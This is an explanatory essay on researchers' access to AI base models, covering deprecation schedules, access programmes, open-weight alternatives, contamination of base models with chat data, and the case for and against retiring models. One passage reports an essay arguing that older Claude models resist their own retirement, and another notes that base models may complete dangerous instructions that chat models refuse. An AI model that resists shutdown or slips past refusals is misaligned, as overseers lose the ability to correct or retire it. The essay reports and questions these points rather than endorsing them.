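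GPT-4 base was also harder to steer. With earlier base models, janus could reach almost any outcome by choosing between branches, but GPT-4 base sometimes settled on one interpretation of the prompt and janus could not steer it away. Small flaws in a prompt could disrupt its output, and several times it generated gibberish, then a complaint about the gibberish, and ended the document. Janus said this was slightly like working with a mode-collapsed model, except that what GPT-4 base got stuck on depended on the prompt. If more capable base models are generally harder to steer, the easy steering that cyborgists valued in code-davinci-002 may have come partly from its limitations.

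The observation most obviously relevant to safety is that the model could often infer who janus was and what janus thought from a few paragraphs of careful writing. With less text, it relied on stereotypes. Gwern suggested that a better predictor extracts more from every detail of a prompt, and that RLHF hides this by training the model to answer everyone in much the same way. If so, a chat model might infer a good deal about its users without showing it, and this would be easier to detect in the base model.

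Janus also reported that GPT-4 base reconstructed the main ideas of the essay *Simulators* from a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice. OpenAI dates most of GPT-4's training data to at least a year before the essay appeared, so the model probably hadn't memorised it. But janus chose the branches, already knew the ideas, and would have recognised any text heading towards them. Janus also did not count how often the guesses about the author were wrong. The notes are therefore weak evidence for any of their hypotheses, but they are a good source of hypotheses for someone with access to test.

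### Can researchers manage without the base model?

Researchers can use base models to study why a chat model behaves as it does. In the introspection work, the base model was essential for showing that post-training had produced the ability to detect injected thoughts. The most direct objection is that safety researchers should study chat models because those are the models people use. This is right when the goal is to decide whether a product is safe to release. A researcher who had tested only Gemma's base model would have wrongly concluded that the model people use couldn't detect injected thoughts.

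Researchers can often use smaller open-weight base models instead of one from a leading company. Calibration in base models hardly depended on size, and West and Potts found the same general pattern at 8 billion parameters as at 70 billion. A researcher who wants to know what DPO does in general doesn't need GPT-4 base. Size matters more for other questions. Base models' advantage at predicting people grew with scale, and Lindsey got the best introspection results from the most capable models he tested. Researchers also can't use an open model to find out where a quirk of one company's chat model came from, because that requires the base model of the same family.

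Janus has offered another alternative to base-model access, saying that the right prompts can put post-trained models such as Claude into a "base model mode", in which they write much as a base model would. An early hint of this came in 2022, when text-davinci-002 chose numbers fairly evenly if the prompt looked like a Python session. This may be good enough for someone who wants strange and varied prose, but it is less promising for measurement. When Shapira and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same plain text, without any chat formatting, the base models still won five to one. A chat model that writes like a base model may still have a chat model's altered probabilities, and a researcher would need the base model to find out.

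## Which base models can researchers use now, and should companies keep them available?

OpenAI shut down its last two public base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, on 28 September 2026, a date it had announced a year ahead. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) later reported that both were no longer available. On the same day, OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had recommended as the replacement for code-davinci-002. It recommended two small chat models to davinci-002 users, one of which, GPT-5 mini, shuts down on 11 December.

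OpenAI said in 2023 that it had no plans to release new models publicly on the completion interface, and there is no sign that this has changed. Its public API therefore almost certainly has no base model left. It is unclear whether any outside researcher can still use GPT-4 base.

The training data for davinci-002 ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so it contained no ChatGPT transcripts. Newer models trained without such transcripts are hard to find. Few people will have missed davinci-002 for its abilities. OpenAI rated its intelligence "Low" and charged $2 per million tokens, about thirteen times the input price of GPT-4o mini.

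### How much notice OpenAI gives now

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. It makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. Actual notice periods have varied.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, first date | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
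| davinci-002 and babbage-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave half the six months' notice its policy promises for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and didn't explain why. Researchers therefore can't count on six months, though even the shorter notice is about thirty times as long as the notice for code-davinci-002 in March 2023.

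It is unclear which of OpenAI's current notice periods would have applied to code-davinci-002. Codex variants now get at least three months' notice, but code-davinci-002 was a free beta, and OpenAI says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Two weeks would have let some academics finish a round of experiments, but it would not have helped a cyborgist who wanted to keep using the model.

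OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, and refers them to its sales team. OpenAI can evidently keep a retired model running for a customer, but few university groups could expect to afford this.

### What the access programmes offer

In 2023, researchers got access to code-davinci-002 through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, and a few also got GPT-4 base. The program now gives up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year, for publicly available models, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. Alignment is first on the list of research areas, but successful applicants can't spend the credit on a base model. At davinci-002's old price, $1,000 would have bought 500 million tokens.

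OpenAI also reviews applications only four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credit, so someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months. The credit lasts a year, but OpenAI promises only six months' notice before withdrawing a model, so it could withdraw the model a researcher planned to use before the credit expires.

A much larger programme is for scientists who use AI in their work. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free access to 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* compares the package to a subscription costing $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is more than twice the largest grant for studying the models themselves. Axios also notes that the programme doesn't include access to the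 models' weights (their parameters) and training data, a central request from people who study AI.

OpenAI is meanwhile closing one of the few ways outsiders could study training on its models. With self-serve fine-tuning, a researcher could train a copy of a model on chosen examples and see how its behaviour changed. OpenAI closed this in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Someone who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that last day would have eight days to study the result, because fine-tuned versions close together with the original. (OpenAI's notices call the original the "base model", but there the phrase means whichever model the customer started from, and GPT-4.1 is a chat model.)

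Anthropic similarly gives free API credits for safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program. The program excludes nonpublic and experimental models, including Claude's base models, which Anthropic has never offered to the public. Anthropic has also made 10,000 free or discounted one-year Claude subscriptions available to scientists in general. Its notice periods for retiring models are shorter than OpenAI's. Anthropic promises at least 60 days on its developer site, but it promised six months in a differently worded and apparently older policy, *Model Deprecations*.

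Google gives academics API credits and higher rate limits for its Gemini models, according to *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Unlike the other two, Google also publishes base models that anyone can download, though these are from its smaller Gemma series, not Gemini.

### Open-weight base models

Most base-model research now depends on open-weight models. These resolve both complaints from 2023, since a developer can't switch off a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models, which gives an idea of how many are available.

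In July 2024, Meta released both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a landmark for its size. Several large releases in 2025 also included base models, among them DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Alibaba released base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in post-trained form. Researchers therefore have to check each release, because "open-weight" doesn't imply that the base model is included.

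Running a large base model takes a lot of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, every billion parameters needs about one gigabyte. The table shows the minimum number of 80-gigabyte accelerators (the chips that run the model) needed to hold just the parameters. Processing text requires additional memory.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Memory at 8 bits (GB) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
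| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 405 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 671 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster, but all the parameters still have to be in memory.

Suppose an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour. Running Gemma on one accelerator then costs $2.50 an hour, and running Llama 3.1 405B on a machine with eight costs $20. A $1,000 grant would pay for 50 hours of Llama. That may be plenty for an automated experiment, because the machine can process hundreds of prompts at once.

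A person using Loom gets much worse value. Someone who requests four continuations of 100 tokens every minute generates 24,000 tokens an hour. At $20 an hour, that is $833 per million tokens, over four hundred times what davinci-002 cost. The machine is idle nearly all the time because the person is reading. If a hundred such users shared it, each would pay 20 cents an hour.

So it matters whether a hosting company sells access to the model by the token. Hyperbolic, a cloud company, did this for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But a host will do it only while enough people pay, and most customers want chat models. Open weights protect researchers from the developer's decisions, but they may still lose cheap access when a host drops the model. Hosts may also store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, which slightly changes the model's probabilities. For a replication,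 the researcher should record the precision as well as the model's name.

### Is a recent base model really a base model?

Llama, Kimi and other recent base models were trained on web data that includes many ChatGPT conversations, articles quoting them, and unlabeled pages written by chat models. As a result, they can learn to write like an AI assistant from next-token prediction alone. This problem mostly didn't affect code-davinci-002, because its training data ended in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

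Some developers also add such material on purpose, because it raises test scores and makes later post-training easier. Towards the end of pretraining, they commonly switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents, which may include worked solutions, questions with answers, and instructions with good responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so a developer can fairly call the result a base model. But instruction tuning often uses the same objective on the same kind of text, and in that case the two differ only in how much of that text is used and when.

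This can distort a comparison between a base model and its chat model. Suppose a model trained without any assistant text would flatter the user in 5% of replies, while the published base model does so in 25% and the chat model in 40%. A researcher with only the last two models would see an increase of 15 percentage points from post-training, when training on assistant-style text, before and after the published checkpoint, had added 35 in total.

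For cyborgists the damage is more direct. They valued base models for having no fixed persona, and a model trained on enough assistant replies may adopt one whenever the prompt contains a question. Researchers can easily run a rough check by giving the model the middle of a ship's log or a forum argument, sampling a hundred completions, and counting how many turn into helpful advice. A high count is a reason to suspect that the training data contained assistant replies, though a low count doesn't prove that it was clean.

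Earlier checkpoints are a better remedy. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind OLMo, publishes its training data and many intermediate copies of its models. It put instruction data into the last part of OLMo 3's base training, but researchers can see this and use a copy from before that point. Arcee AI went further in January 2026 when it released Trinity Large, a model of about 400 billion parameters. Alongside the ordinary base model, it published TrueBase, an earlier checkpoint trained without instruction data. But earlier checkpoints have had less training, which may explain part of any difference between them and the chat model.

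### What kind of access research needs

In 2023, the year of the Codex shutdown, Bucknall and Trager examined what access outside researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Prompting a model and reading its outputs was enough for many capability evaluations, but alignment research often needed deeper access. They called for stable model versions, which would address the reproducibility complaint, and for access to model families, which would let researchers compare models that differ in a known way.

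If alignment research often needs more than an API, then the API access that people protested to keep in 2023 was less useful for that research than they implied. The cyborgists did their work through an API, but later work, such as tracing introspection inside Gemma, required the model's parameters.

Researchers can still do useful work with a base model without having its parameters. A company could keep the parameters on its own servers while supplying log-probabilities and letting approved researchers fine-tune the model. West and Potts's random-number test and much of the work on calibration need only samples or probabilities.

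### The case for retiring models

Companies' most practical reason for not keeping models available is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs its own accelerators, because its parameters have to be in memory before it can process a prompt, and it needs engineers to keep it working as hardware and software change. Keeping an old model available therefore adds cost even if users generate the same total amount of text.

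Running the eight-accelerator machine all year costs about $175,000, whether researchers use it constantly or once a month. That is little for a leading AI company, but it pays for only one copy of one model with no spare capacity, and OpenAI alone has retired dozens of models. If researchers accept limited hours, opening the model one day a week would cut the rent to about $25,000 a year, though it would not reduce the engineers' time in the same proportion.

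Misuse is the second reason. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that restricting access to weights helps prevent it. Much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but its refusals come mostly from post-training, so a base model may complete dangerous instructions that the chat model would refuse to write. This is a serious objection to releasing the base weights of the strongest current models. It is a weaker objection to hosted access for approved people, since the company can log their prompts and revoke their access. It is weaker still for an old model like code-davinci-002, because anyone who wants an uncensored model can download a far more capable one.

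Companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that collect a model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic worries that the copies are nearly as capable as the leading models but lack comparable safeguards. Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new defences cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent.

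The features researchers most want, such as full log-probabilities, would also help people trying to copy a model. Log-probabilities show how likely the model considered every possible next token, while a sampled token shows only which one was chosen. But copiers want the abilities of the newest models, many of which come from post-training. They also work on an industrial scale, whereas a company can hold a few dozen known researchers to a strict token limit. Companies have even less reason to fear copying of a model that competitors overtook years ago.

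### The case for keeping them

The research case for keeping old base models available is that researchers may need them for questions nobody has thought of yet. When janus and Conjecture argued about mode collapse, they needed code-davinci-002, a use nobody had planned for when OpenAI trained it. Tests such as Lindsey's for introspection become more informative when researchers can run them on several generations of models and look for a trend. A company could run these tests on its own archived models, but it has little time for old models and little incentive to look for embarrassing results. Anthropic lists restricting research on past models among the downsides of retiring them.

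*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) makes a broader case against retiring models. Starlight wrote it on behalf of Anima Labs, a research lab that janus founded with Antra Tessera, though the founders did not review the essay before it appeared. Starlight argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them anyway is a problem for alignment as well as disrespectful. Newer models object less, which Starlight suspects is a sign of unhealthy adaptation rather than contentment.

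This is an argument for keeping chat models, because its evidence is what Claude says about itself in interviews, and a base model has no settled character to interview. Given the same prompt twice, a base model could write a plea against its own shutdown one time and a willing farewell the next. Whether or not the argument holds for Claude, it gives little reason to bring back code-davinci-002.

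Opponents of retirement have also answered the cost argument by pointing out that demand for an old model usually falls, so a company could lower its rate limits and recover most of the capacity. It could also hand the model to a foundation that would take on the hosting, the legal risk and the secrecy obligations. Lowering rate limits stops saving money once demand is so low that one machine is more than enough. Handing over the model requires the company to trust an outsider with its weights, which is hard to imagine for a recent model and easier for one from 2022.

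A company can retire a model without ending all access to it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because researchers found it interesting, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. A similar approval process would suit old base models well, because few people want them and most of those people know one another.

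### What preserving the weights would give researchers

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting weights can't be undone, but if they are kept, Anthropic can make old models available again if it finds a way to serve them cheaply, and a regulator can still investigate one.

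The commitment doesn't give researchers access now or set a date for it, so they can't check a paper about a retired Claude model until Anthropic decides to let them. It also doesn't mention base checkpoints. Anthropic has released Claude only after post-training, so on a plain reading the commitment covers the chat model but not the base model it came from, unless the base model also had significant internal use. If Anthropic deleted the base model, a researcher in 2035 might be able to study how an old Claude model behaved but not how post-training had changed it.

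Adding base checkpoints to the promise would be cheap. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which costs perhaps $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Anthropic already has to guard the chat version of the same model.
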